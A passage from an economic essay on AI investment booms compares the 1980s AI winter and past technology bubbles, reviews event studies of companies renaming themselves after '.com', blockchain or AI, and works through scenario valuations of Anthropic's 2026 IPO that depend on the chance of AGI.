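These products did narrow jobs, but governments were also funding something more general. In 1982 Japan started its ten-year Fifth Generation project to build a computer that could "think, talk and respond to voice commands", in the words of the Los Angeles Times (1989). The newspaper compared the project's planned scale to that of the American moon landing. The announcement shocked other countries, and Western research quickly reoriented to match it, according to Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. Britain started the roughly £350 million Alvey programme. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to a history by Alex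 Roland and Philip Shiman. These rival programmes fit van Lente's promise–requirement cycle.

The commercial market for AI failed first. Expert systems were costly to update and made absurd mistakes in situations their rules did not cover. Around 1987, ordinary workstations became fast enough to run Lisp at a much lower price, and demand for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics, the best-known maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. In 1987, Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, sharply cut funding for AI. Researchers call the years that followed an "AI winter", and many stopped using the term "AI" for their work.

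Japan kept funding the Fifth Generation project until 1992 but spent less than the early publicity had suggested. The American press had written of billions of dollars, while *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. American scientists who were shown the project's computer in October 1989 were impressed, but it was less advanced than people had expected, and no version of it could think or hold a conversation.

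Taxpayers, venture capitalists and corporate customers bore most of the losses, and few members of the public had money at stake. The booms left behind mainly knowledge. Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents and 100 free software packages from the Japanese project, and Watkins, drawing on a 1992 New York Times report, mentions hundreds or perhaps thousands of trained engineers. One committee credited the project with a large advance in parallel processing, in which many processors share a calculation. Today's AI also relies on parallel processing, but its chips derive mainly from video game graphics hardware.

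### Why famous crashes are a biased sample

People remember these booms because they ended badly, so an estimate of crash risk based on them would be too high.

The British railway boom of the 1830s is a counterexample. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Relative to the economy, it was as large as an investment of about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010. Few people have heard of it now, but investors in the 1840s remembered it, and Odlyzko thinks it misled them into expecting another recovery when their own shares began to fall.

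Greenwood and colleagues avoided this bias by selecting industries for their price rise, regardless of what happened next. (Their paper is an earlier version of the 2019 study that Wang and Chen cite.) They searched US share returns from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had gained at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and after subtracting the market's return. To exclude mere recoveries, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 cases. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years, and 21 of the 40 crashed. Health shares were among the 19 that did not. They more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

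The risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise:

| Gain over two years | Share of cases followed by a crash |
|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% |
| At least 50% | 20% |
| At least 100% | 53% |
| At least 150% (15 cases) | 80% |

Yet investors who bought after a 100% rise did no worse than the market on average. Over the next two years, the industries that crashed returned –42% and the others returned 46%, for an average of about zero, which was also about what the market returned. Betting against the rise was hard too, because even in the 21 cases that crashed, prices first rose by a further 30% on average.

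The forty cases also amount to fewer than forty independent ones, because industries in the same boom tend to crash together. Four cases come from the stock market boom of the late 1920s and another four from the dot-com boom. In a second sample, 53 of 107 similar rises in 31 other countries ended in a crash, which is reassuring, although the two samples overlap in time.

The most useful result for judging the AI boom is that price rises that ended in a crash were more likely to have accelerated and become more volatile than those that didn't. The companies involved had also issued more new shares, and newer companies had risen more than older ones. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the American data. Rapid revenue growth is therefore weaker evidence against a crash than it seems, which is consistent with the history of radio.

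Other researchers have started from technologies instead of share prices. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) examined 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. It counts any rapid rise and later decline in share price as a bubble, whether or not the price ever exceeded fundamental value. Shareholders who held from the start of the bubble to its end still beat the market on average. But a list of major innovations leaves out those that failed, whose investors presumably did worse.

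Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970, including many that never had a bubble, to find out what makes one more likely. They identify four conditions: uncertainty about who will profit, companies whose fortunes depend on the new technology alone, a story that gets investors to agree, and an influx of novices. They also compare how the same technology was financed in two cities. Charles Brush's electric arc lights went on show in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, and a few wealthy local businessmen financed his company privately. In London, where small investors could easily buy shares and pay up to two weeks later, Brush's British licensee and its offshoots became part of a bubble in the spring of 1882. Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge that a single pair of cities proves little, but the comparison suggests that access to shares matters as well as the technology. The railway subscribers,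 however, suggest that a mania doesn't need many novices.

Historical episodes can disprove general claims, such as that a steep rise always ends in a crash, but a handful of them is not enough to estimate how likely the AI boom is to end badly. The best available starting point is the crash rate of about one in two that Greenwood and colleagues found after a 100% rise, adjusted for the ways today's boom is unusual.

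### How the current boom differs

| Boom | Revenue | Debt | Concentration | Lifetime of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | £6 million in 1845; £15 million in 1852 | Shares bought in instalments; some heavy company borrowing | Hundreds of companies | Many decades |
| Radio, 1920s | US equipment sales of $843 million in 1929 | Many investors borrowed to buy shares | RCA dominant, with many small rivals | Years for equipment; decades for networks |
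| Dot-coms and telecoms | Tiny at many dot-coms; substantial in telecoms | Little at dot-coms; heavy in telecoms | Hundreds of dot-coms; fewer network owners | Decades for fibre |
| AI, 1980s | Billions of dollars by 1988 | Little; governments and companies paid | Many small companies | A few years for Lisp machines |
| AI, 2020s | $115.8 billion at Nvidia in one quarter | Low at first; rising quickly in 2026 | A few very large companies | About six years for chips; decades for buildings |

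Revenue is the clearest difference in investors' favour. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. No company in the earlier booms earned anything comparable. However, some of Nvidia's customers depend on money from investors, including Nvidia itself. Demand for chips is real today, but the buyers may not earn enough from them to keep buying.

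Usage also favours today's investors. Most of the fibre of 2001 carried no traffic, while in October 2026 customers wanted more AI computing power than suppliers could provide. Many of the companies that own AI infrastructure are also financially stronger than their predecessors. A railway company of 1846 had only its unfinished line, but Alphabet and Microsoft had large profits before the boom and could survive an expensive mistake. Shareholders could still lose a lot even if the companies survive, since share prices may already include the profits expected from AI.

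That financial strength is diminishing. The big technology companies paid for their first AI data centres largely out of their own cash flow, but in 2026 they turned increasingly to bonds. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building programme had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Their position now looks more like that of the telecoms companies of 2000 than that of the dot-coms, which mostly spent shareholders' money.

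Concentration means that much of the spending comes from companies that can afford losses, but it also exposes people who never chose to bet on AI. Five technology companies made up about 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in late 2025, so anyone with an ordinary index fund had a large stake in them. In the 1980s, by contrast, most savers could ignore the collapse of the Lisp machine market.

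AI investment is large relative to the economy, but not unprecedented. The Wall Street Journal estimated in September 2026 that it had reached 3.6% of American GDP, compared with 1.1% for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003. British railway investment was roughly 7% of GDP in 1847, according to Odlyzko's figures.

The short life of AI chips is the clearest disadvantage today's investors face compared with earlier ones. British railways had until 1905 to exceed the forecasts of 1845, and idle fibre was still usable when video streaming arrived. Companies typically write off AI chips over about six years, and better chips may make them uncompetitive sooner. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending would reach about $765 billion in 2026. If investors require a 10% return and the assets last 30 years, that one year's spending must bring in about $81 billion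 a year after running costs. If they last six years, it must bring in about $176 billion a year, starting almost immediately. The true figure is in between, because part of the money goes on buildings and power supplies that last much longer than chips.

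## What a fashionable label does to a company's price

In the dot-com boom, some companies raised their share prices just by adding ".com" to their names, and others have since tried the same with "blockchain" and "AI". These cases help researchers separate a name's effect on the share price from that of the underlying business, because a company can change its name in a day but needs months or years to change what it sells.

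### How an event study works

The usual method is an event study, which the consulting firm Brattle describes in *How Event Studies Can Be Applied to Crypto Markets* (2023). Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market or its industry, and use that to calculate its expected return for the day of the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

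Suppose an invented company's shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%, and the company announces a new name on Monday:

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1.0% | +1.2% | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Tuesday | –0.5% | –0.6% | +0.9% | +1.5% |
| Wednesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | –1.7% | –2.3% |

The cumulative abnormal return over the three days is 7%. To judge whether Monday's jump could be chance, researchers compare it with ordinary days. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%, a jump of 7.8% is 2.6 standard deviations, which would happen by chance on about one day in a hundred. Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging over many companies. With 100 unrelated announcements, the standard deviation of the average is 0.3%. But companies tend to adopt a fashionable label in the same few months, when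 the same market mood affects all their shares, so the average is less precise than that.

An abnormal return shows that investors revalued the company, but they may have been right to do so. A new name can be the first public sign of a new business, and if that business is promising, the price should rise. Researchers can check this by comparing companies that have real plans with companies that don't, and by watching whether the gain lasts.

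### Dot-com names

Companies adopted fashionable names before the internet existed. Around 1960, when investors wanted anything that sounded electronic, a company that sold records door to door renamed itself Space-Tone before going public. Its shares rose from $2 to $14 within a few weeks. In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, the fund manager Owen Lamont takes this example from the economist Burton Malkiel.

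Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that adopted dot-com names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares returned about 74% more than expected, and the gain did not reverse afterwards. It was about the same for companies with a lot of internet business as for companies with little, which makes it hard to explain as a response to news about a change of business. Investors learned little when a company that already made its money online added ".com" to its name, so its shares should have risen much less than those of a company entering the industry.

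The lack of a reversal doesn't show that the higher prices were justified. The companies changed their names while the Nasdaq was still rising, and a gain can easily last for months when the whole industry is overpriced. Lamont also points out that almost all of the 95 companies traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on a major exchange. Few investors follow such shares, and a small amount of buying can move their prices a long way. For some companies, the new name may have worked mainly as advertising, by bringing the shares to investors' attention.

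After the crash, many companies dropped their dot-com names. In *Name Changes*, Rau reports that he, Cooper and several co-authors studied these companies in a 2005 sequel and found an abnormal return of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Investors had also rewarded companies for adding the label during the boom. Rau sees both as reactions to a cosmetic change that managers had timed to exploit investors' mood. The sequel is weaker evidence about the effect of a name alone, because a company that dropped ".com" in 2001 may also have been closing a website that lost money.

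A mutual fund's share price depends on what the fund owns, so a new name cannot raise the price directly, but it can attract investors. Rau, Cooper and Huseyin Gulen found that funds tended to rename themselves after whichever investment style had recently earned high returns. In the year after the change, these funds took in about 30% more new money than expected, although their performance did not improve.

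### Blockchain announcements

Listed American companies report important events on Form 8-K. Stephanie Cheng and three colleagues searched the 8-Ks filed between January 2009 and June 2018 for words such as "blockchain" and "bitcoin", and found 82 companies with enough data to analyse (*Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They classified each company by its first such filing. "Existing" companies had a track record in the technology or a significant commitment to it. "Speculative" companies had neither, and their filings were more likely to mention blockchain vaguely, for example as a future plan.

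Speculative companies' shares rose sharply at first (over seven days, in the journal version), then lost most of the gain within 30 days. Existing companies' shares hardly moved, probably because investors already knew about their projects. The initial reaction was stronger when Bitcoin's price had been rising. Managers seem to have noticed the opportunity, because speculative companies made up 77% of those that first disclosed blockchain plans after January 2017, when Bitcoin was soaring.

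The companies with the least news to report gained the most, and their gains did not last. This is hard to explain if the label conveyed good news.

Other blockchain studies used wider samples. *I am a blockchain too* covers 713 announcements worldwide and reports an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day, with higher returns for smaller companies and for speculative announcements. In *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation*, Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2021) found that shares rose by nearly 13% on average at the first news that a company was investing in the technology. They fell back over the next three months, but there was little or no reversal when the investment was credible. So investors were reacting partly to real information, but they initially paid for the label even without it.

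### Companies that rename themselves after AI

In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI computing company called NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in a day. Brown (2026) reports in *A rose ai by any other name* that the share price went from just over $2 to more than $24 and was back below $10 by the end of the month.

Allbirds did announce a real change, with the sale of its shoe business for $39 million and a plan to raise $50 million for the new one. But its market value rose from $22 million to $148 million, by Lamont's figures. Even if Allbirds had already received both sums and had no debts, it would have held only $89 million in cash. Investors were paying the rest for the prospects of an AI business it had yet to build.

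Most companies that add "AI" to their names get no such jump. Lamont counted 33 AI-themed name changes on major American exchanges between the start of 2023 and April 2026, 17 of them in 2025. He lists eleven that, as far as he knows, came without dramatic price rises. He suggests Allbirds was different because investors already knew the brand, which had been worth over $3 billion in 2021. News coverage gives a misleading impression because a renamed company whose shares stay flat isn't very newsworthy.

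A later count reports a larger rise, though not in abnormal returns. *AI Rebrands* (Farran, 2026) found 28 American companies that had rebranded or pivoted towards AI since 2023. At their peaks, they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, a rise of 106%. By July 2026 they had lost more than half of that gain, and seven were worth less than at the start. The 106% figure doesn't subtract the rise in the rest of the market, and it uses each company's highest value, which would produce a large gain for any group of volatile shares.

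Some pivots are real, and an investor who dismissed every former crypto company as an opportunist would have missed CoreWeave. The company started in 2017 mining the cryptocurrency ethereum, and later closed that business to rent out computing power. It went public in 2025 at a valuation of $23 billion, according to Kitco's *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026), and its shares rose another 64% in the first months of 2026.

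Lamont's best evidence that words alone can move share prices comes from companies whose businesses had not changed, so the price moves could not reflect news of a change. When quantum computing became fashionable in late 2024, shares in several companies with "quantum" in their names soared although the companies had no quantum computing business. Shares in Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company in New Jersey, swung in response to political news about the island of Greenland.

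All these companies are small, and it is unclear how much they reveal about Nvidia, which was worth about $4.8 trillion when Lamont was writing. Lamont thinks they are slightly relevant. In 1999 the wild prices of tiny internet companies showed what kind of shares investors wanted, and the same demand led investors to overpay for Cisco, a large networking company.

### AI talk and AI hiring

Far more companies talk about AI than rename themselves after it. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality* reports that the number of sentences about AI on earnings calls, where executives present quarterly results to investors, rose more than fivefold after the release of ChatGPT. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports that the number of listed companies in China that mentioned AI in their quarterly earnings communications grew by more than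 380% between 2022 and 2025. Some of this talk is AI washing, or overstating how much a company uses AI, and regulators have begun to bring cases over it.

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compares executives' statements about AI with AI employment at 721 American companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured "AI talk" by counting AI-related terms in executives' prepared remarks, after using ChatGPT to keep only statements about the company's own current AI work. "AI walk" is the percentage of a company's jobs that involve AI, calculated from employees' résumés.

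Companies that talked more about AI tended to employ more AI specialists, mostly because large, rich companies do more of both. But when a company increased its AI talk, it did not go on to hire more AI specialists over the next two years, although before 2019 it usually had. Employing AI specialists predicted later AI patents, but talking about AI did not.

Talking about AI still seemed to raise share prices. An increase of one standard deviation in AI mentions, roughly the gap between a company that never mentions AI and one among the 5% that mention it most, was associated with an extra return of about 0.25% over the three days around an earnings announcement. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $2.5 million. The gain lasted if AI specialists joined the company within a year, but otherwise the shares ended up about 1.2% below the benchmark after 360 days.

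Li controlled for earnings surprises, company size and research spending, so the 0.25% is not simply a reaction to good profits. But it may not be a reaction to the executives' words either, because the regressions in the 2025 version match each announcement's return with AI talk from the previous quarter, which investors had already heard. The long-run result also relies on hindsight, because nobody could know on the day of the call which companies would fail to hire.

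The estimates changed in Li's 2026 conference poster, which counts plans for future AI work instead of current work. The three-day gain is about 0.2% and becomes a loss of 1.9% within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI walk goes with an extra return of 9.3% over twelve months, compared with about 25% in the earlier version. The estimates have the same direction in both versions, but the size of the reward for real investment is uncertain.

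Executives also talk more about AI when they have more to gain. After ChatGPT came out, AI talk rose much more at companies whose chief executives' wealth depended heavily on the share price than at companies where it depended little, though hiring barely differed. Companies also talked more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, and investors rewarded that talk about seven times as much as usual. A higher share price is worth most to a company at those times, which makes it harder to believe that executives were just describing their work.

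Funds that specialise in AI were more likely to own companies that talked about AI, but only if the companies also hired for AI roles.

Studies that look at longer periods or larger companies find less reward for vague claims. In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues read the AI mentions in American companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018 and classified about 60% of them as "actionable", meaning they described concrete plans. Actionable mentions raised the company's Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to what its assets would cost to replace, while speculative mentions had no effect. This is compatible with the blockchain studies, because a jump that vanishes within a month would hardly show up in yearly data, and most of these filings predate the AI boom. Companies that described concrete plans also went on to spend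 more on research and file more patents, so the study mainly measures the value of credible plans. In *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, Kurter and Bhatti examined 138 announcements by 53 of Britain's largest listed companies between 2019 and 2023 and found at most a marginal effect.

Hiring is an imperfect measure of real AI work. A company can buy AI from a supplier without employing any specialists, and some companies keep quiet about their AI investment so that competitors won't copy it. *Caught up in the AI rat race* calls this "AI hushing". It ranks companies from 1 to 10 on how much AI investment they disclose and on how much they actually invest, then subtracts the second rank from the first. A positive score indicates washing and a negative score indicates hushing, so a company that ranks 9 for disclosure and 3 for investment scores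 +6, which indicates washing. Other data cast doubt on the large returns to hiring that Li reports. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* describes a study of companies' public signs of AI adoption, including job postings at 536 companies. None of these signs was associated with better profit margins, and the pattern for share performance was similar.

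### The AI premium in private rounds

Start-ups that describe themselves as AI companies raise money at higher valuations than other start-ups. Carta, which manages shareholder records for start-ups, compared the two groups' median valuations in 2024, excluding the new money raised. Start-ups usually raise a seed round first, followed by Series A, Series B and so on.

| Round | Other start-ups | AI start-ups | AI premium |
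|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $12.8 million | $17.8 million | 39% |
| Series A | $40 million | $49.5 million | 24% |
| Series B | $97.6 million | $137.1 million | 40% |
| Series C | $233.7 million | $315 million | 35% |
| Series D | $229 million | $689.9 million | 201% |

Carta's *The AI Valuation Premium Stayed Hot Throughout 2024* warns that its Series D figure is unreliable because few non-AI companies raised a Series D that year. In 2025, AI companies were valued 38% higher than non-AI companies at Series A and 193% higher at Series E and later, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets*. The premium is much larger for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Carta reports that their median Series A valuation in early 2026 was $300 million, compared with $55 million for non-AI start-ups.

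These premiums don't measure the effect of a label, because Carta's figures compare different companies rather than the same company before and after an announcement, as an event study does. AI start-ups may be growing faster or employing people with scarcer skills, and investors would pay more for such companies with or without the AI label. AI companies may also be granting new investors more generous special rights, which would inflate their reported valuations.

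Comparing start-ups within one industry removes some of these differences. Among start-ups that sell e-commerce software, those using AI had a median valuation 86% above the others in 2024 and 22% above them in 2025, according to figures from the data company PitchBook reported by Digital Commerce 360. The premium shrank because the median for the others rose from about $36 million to $67 million, much faster than the AI start-ups' rise from $67 million to $82 million.

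The premium also becomes harder to interpret as more companies adopt the label. According to Beauhurst's *AI Has Repriced the Entire Venture Market*, AI had become the default description for much seed-stage fundraising in Britain by the first half of 2026. If nearly every ambitious founder calls their company an AI company, the remaining start-ups are an unusual group to compare them with, and the premium could grow even if investors ignored the label.

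### Missing evidence on "AGI"

None of these studies estimates the effect of the term "AGI". Li's list of AI-related words changes every year and may include it, but Li does not report separate results for it. Carta's foundation-model category comes closest, since some of those companies say they are trying to build AGI. But the category also includes companies that don't, and it doesn't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of everything else about the business.

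An event study of AGI claims would be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made some of the best-known claims, were raising money in private rounds during the years these studies cover, so they had no daily share price. Executives of listed companies often mention AGI on an earnings call or at a product launch, when investors are also reacting to profits or to the product, which makes the effect of the claim hard to isolate.

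The results for "AI" and "blockchain" may not apply to claims about AGI. Most of the large price jumps happened at small companies entering a fashionable industry, whereas an AI laboratory already works in one. It is more like the existing blockchain companies, whose shares hardly moved when they mentioned the technology. But those companies were mostly describing projects that investors already knew about. A laboratory that says AGI will arrive in two years instead of ten is giving investors a new forecast, and if they believe it, they have reason to change the price.

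## How a small chance of AGI can support a large valuation

Investors can pay more for a company because of AGI without thinking AGI is likely. If the payoff is large enough, a one-in-twenty chance can account for more than half of the price.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It set the price at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). This "fully diluted" figure includes shares that holders of options and convertible notes can still claim. FutureSearch valued the existing shares alone at $0.92 trillion to $1.02 trillion for prices of $70 to $78, which implies about $1.1 trillion at $83. The diluted figure suits the calculation below because everyone with an option would exercise it if Anthropic became worth many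 trillions.

### The scenario formula

An investor can split the future into two cases and average them:

Value = (1 − p) × ordinary value + p × AGI value

The AGI value is what the company is worth today if AGI arrives and the company captures the gains. The ordinary value is what it is worth today otherwise, and p is the probability of the AGI case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic's ordinary value is $0.6 trillion and its AGI value is $20 trillion. The price of $1.5 trillion is then fair if:

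p = (1.5 − 0.6) ÷ (20 − 0.6) = 4.6%

If the company would be worth only $10 trillion with AGI, the probability of AGI must be 9.6% to justify the current price. At a probability of 4.6%, which requires a higher AGI value, the AGI case accounts for 62% of the price. A buyer who accepts the 4.6% estimate should still expect a 95% chance of ending up with shares worth 40% of what they cost.

If investors want a 12% annual return, a company that won't make a profit for ten years would have to be worth about $62 trillion by then to be worth $20 trillion today. Valued at 25 times yearly profit, it would need to earn about $2.5 trillion a year, which is 13 times Nvidia's recent profit and about 2% of the world's current output.

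A low p doesn't imply doubt about AGI, because p is the chance that AGI arrives in time, the company is one of the winners, and its shareholders are able to collect. An investor who puts these chances at 50%, 12% and 80% gets a p of 4.8%. Someone equally confident about AGI who gives Anthropic a 3% chance of winning would find the shares far too expensive.

The timing of the payoff also matters. If it came ten years later than the investor assumed, the AGI case would be worth $6.4 trillion today instead of $20 trillion, and p would have to be 15%.

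Probably few buyers did this calculation. In August 2026, a report carried by Euronext described investors applying a multiple to Anthropic's forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion. The IPO price is nearly eight times that forecast. The formula shows what a buyer would have to believe to justify a price. Where pessimists cannot easily bet against the shares, that belief may be only the optimists'.

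### What the price requires without AGI

Suppose investors buy Anthropic shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation and want a return of 12% a year. If the company pays no dividends, it must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12¹⁰ = $4.66 trillion in ten years. If its shares then sell for 25 times yearly profit, it must earn $186 billion a year, about as much as Nvidia does now. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). If it kept a fifth of its revenue as profit, that revenue would need to grow by 30% a year for ten years.

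The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou gives a lower profit requirement in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026). He calculates that a $1.4 trillion valuation, also at 25 times earnings, requires a sustained annual profit of $56 billion. But this calculation doesn't include a return for waiting, so if the profit took ten years to arrive, investors would only get their money back.

Growth of 30% a year for a decade is rare, but Anthropic has recently grown much faster. It took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and more than three times that in one quarter of 2026. Growth then slowed. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) attributes the slowdown to OpenAI's gains in market share, a shortage of computing power, and some customers' move to cheaper open models.

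Damodaran values Anthropic at $1.48 trillion using an ordinary cash-flow model with no separate AGI case. According to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report, he assumes revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a discount rate of 9.74%. His range for 2036 revenue is $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

In October 2026, the research firm New Constructs made headlines by valuing Anthropic at about $150 billion. That estimate ($144 billion before rounding) comes from its lowest scenario, in which growth slows to 20% a year from 2028. With growth of 36%, its estimate is $1.1 trillion. Dina reports that even in the lowest scenario, Anthropic earns $89 billion after tax in 2035. Valued at 25 times earnings and discounted at 12% a year, that profit alone would justify a valuation of about $800 billion today. The $144 billion estimate must therefore depend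 on other assumptions, such as heavy spending before 2035 or a much lower valuation of profits after that year.

Each estimate implies a different chance of AGI at the IPO price:

| Ordinary value | p if AGI value is $20 trillion | p if AGI value is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.144 trillion (New Constructs, lowest) | 6.8% | 13.8% |
| $0.6 trillion (illustration) | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| $1.1 trillion (New Constructs, middle) | 2.1% | 4.5% |
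| $1.48 trillion (Damodaran) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Analysts who agree completely about AGI can therefore disagree about the price, and an investor who accepts Damodaran's forecast barely needs AGI to justify it. But his forecast already implies major AI progress, because customers are unlikely to pay one company $1 trillion a year unless AI does a great deal of paid work. An investor who adds an AGI case on top may count some of the same profits twice.

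### How uncertainty about growth raises value

A company's growth can also fall anywhere within a range, rather than in one of two cases. Pástor and Veronesi (2006) argue in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* that a wider range makes a company more valuable, even if the average growth forecast stays the same.

A small chance of AGI can support a large valuation because growth compounds. A company that earns $1 billion and grows 15% a year will earn $4.0 billion after ten years. If its annual growth is equally likely to be 0% or 30%, it will earn either $1 billion or $13.8 billion, for an average of $7.4 billion. Average growth is 15% in both examples, but average earnings are higher in the second because the gain from faster growth is much larger than the loss from slower growth.

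If the growth rate g is normally distributed, the general formula is:

E[exp(gT)] = exp(mT + s²T²/2)

The left side is the average factor by which profit grows over T years. The mean growth rate is m, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how unsure investors are about g. The formula treats g as unknown today but constant from year to year. Without uncertainty, profit would grow by exp(mT), so uncertainty multiplies the average by exp(s²T²/2):

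| Standard deviation of growth | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1.13 times | 1.65 times |
| 10 percentage points | 1.65 times | 7.4 times |
| 15 percentage points | 3.1 times | 90 times |

A few extreme outcomes produce most of this increase. With a standard deviation of 10 points over 20 years, only about 16% of outcomes reach the average, so a company can be worth its price even if its profits have about an 84% chance of falling short of that average.

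Pástor and Veronesi applied a more detailed version of this idea to March 10, 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked and its companies sold for 8.55 times their book value, the net worth shown in their accounts. In one case from their working paper (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004), investors expect Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points more on book value each year than older companies do. The case also assumes that competition ends this advantage after 20 years on average, and that investors want 3% a year more from the stock market than from safe bonds. If investors were certain of the 3-point advantage, the model would give a price of only 4.87 times book value. If they were uncertain about it, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points, the model would give the actual price.

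An analyst could justify almost any price by assuming enough uncertainty, so Pástor and Veronesi checked whether the uncertainty they assumed also fit the volatility of share prices. Greater uncertainty should make prices swing more, because each piece of news changes investors' forecasts more. Their assumption implied yearly volatility of about 47%, close to the 41% to 47% they measured in 2000. With no uncertainty, the model gave about 25%. They concluded that the Nasdaq's price was consistent with rational investors, but did not claim that investors had been fully rational. The check is limited because prices also swing widely in a bubble. They also found Amazon and Priceline hard to fit, because growth assumptions that worked for Cisco and Yahoo implied volatility of 147% for Amazon and 192% for Priceline.

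The theory implies that a company's valuation can fall as uncertainty shrinks, even if nobody lowers their central forecast. In the 20-year example, a drop in the standard deviation from 10 points to 5 reduces average future profit by 78%. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the theory to AI and predicts that the ratio of prices to earnings will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

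### Who would keep the gains

The AGI case requires one company to keep a large part of what AGI produces. In *Technology Bubbles* (2025), the Nobel laureate economist Krugman observes that a technology can transform the economy without making its pioneers rich. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), he grants for the sake of argument that AI will speed up growth and shift income from workers to owners of capital. Even then, the leading companies' valuations would make sense only if those companies captured the profits, which he doubts. Open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, offer most of the performance for a fraction of the price. Krugman says he is less sure that this is a bubble than he was about housing twenty years ago.

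The economist Dean Baker makes the same argument with prices in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026). AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Baker estimates that a cheap Chinese model can write seventy-five 20-page papers for 47 cents, while the most expensive American models cost up to $40 for the same amount of text. OpenAI and Anthropic sell cheap models too, but earning $500 billion a year at 50 cents per million tokens would require selling a billion billion tokens, or 75 trillion such papers.

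Baker exaggerates in saying that almost nobody has a use for the most advanced models. More than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the past year. AI agents also use tokens while they work, so demand for tokens can far exceed the amount of text people want to read. Cheap models that handle today's tasks would not compete with a system that could do jobs they cannot.

However, that system's owner would have to stay ahead, and Phalippou notes that the technological leader in AI can change within months. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models reduce the price of running AI by 30% to 50% a year. If the price falls by 40% a year, customers must use two thirds more AI each year to keep revenue level.

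Much of AI's value may also go to chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers. Phalippou asks how much, since Anthropic has committed about $901 billion to computing and infrastructure. He also notes that only 22 points separated the top four model providers in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A 22-point lead there means users prefer the top company's answer to the fourth company's about 53% of the time.

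Defenders of the valuations reply that customers do not reconsider their supplier each time a new model tops a leaderboard. Anthropic argues, as Damodaran summarises it, that its models become so integral to customers' operations that customers will not give them up. He adds that this has not been fully tested yet. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to use its profits from business customers to train better models and extend its lead.

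The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's computing costs have fallen from more than 250% of its quarterly revenue to 48%, according to Damodaran, so it now keeps more of what customers pay. But customers are leaving for competitors. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) mention in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that AT&T is moving more of its work to open models. By Damodaran's figures, Anthropic also had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in the first half of 2026, although in its October prospectus the company claimed an operating profit for the latest quarter.

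Bernstein and Cummings think large AI profits will probably come, but too late. In estimates they compare, the companies building AI infrastructure need an additional $2.4 to $3.0 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, five or six times what they make now.

Competition lowers p, the AGI value or both, but it doesn't have to reduce either to zero. It also limits what investors can consistently believe about all the laboratories together. If four of them were competing for a single $20 trillion prize and each one's price required a 4.6% chance of winning it, the chances would add up to about 18%, which is possible. If each price required a 30% chance, the total would be 120%, which is impossible, so at least one company would be overpriced. Krugman's objection is therefore more serious for the AI sector as a whole than for any one company.

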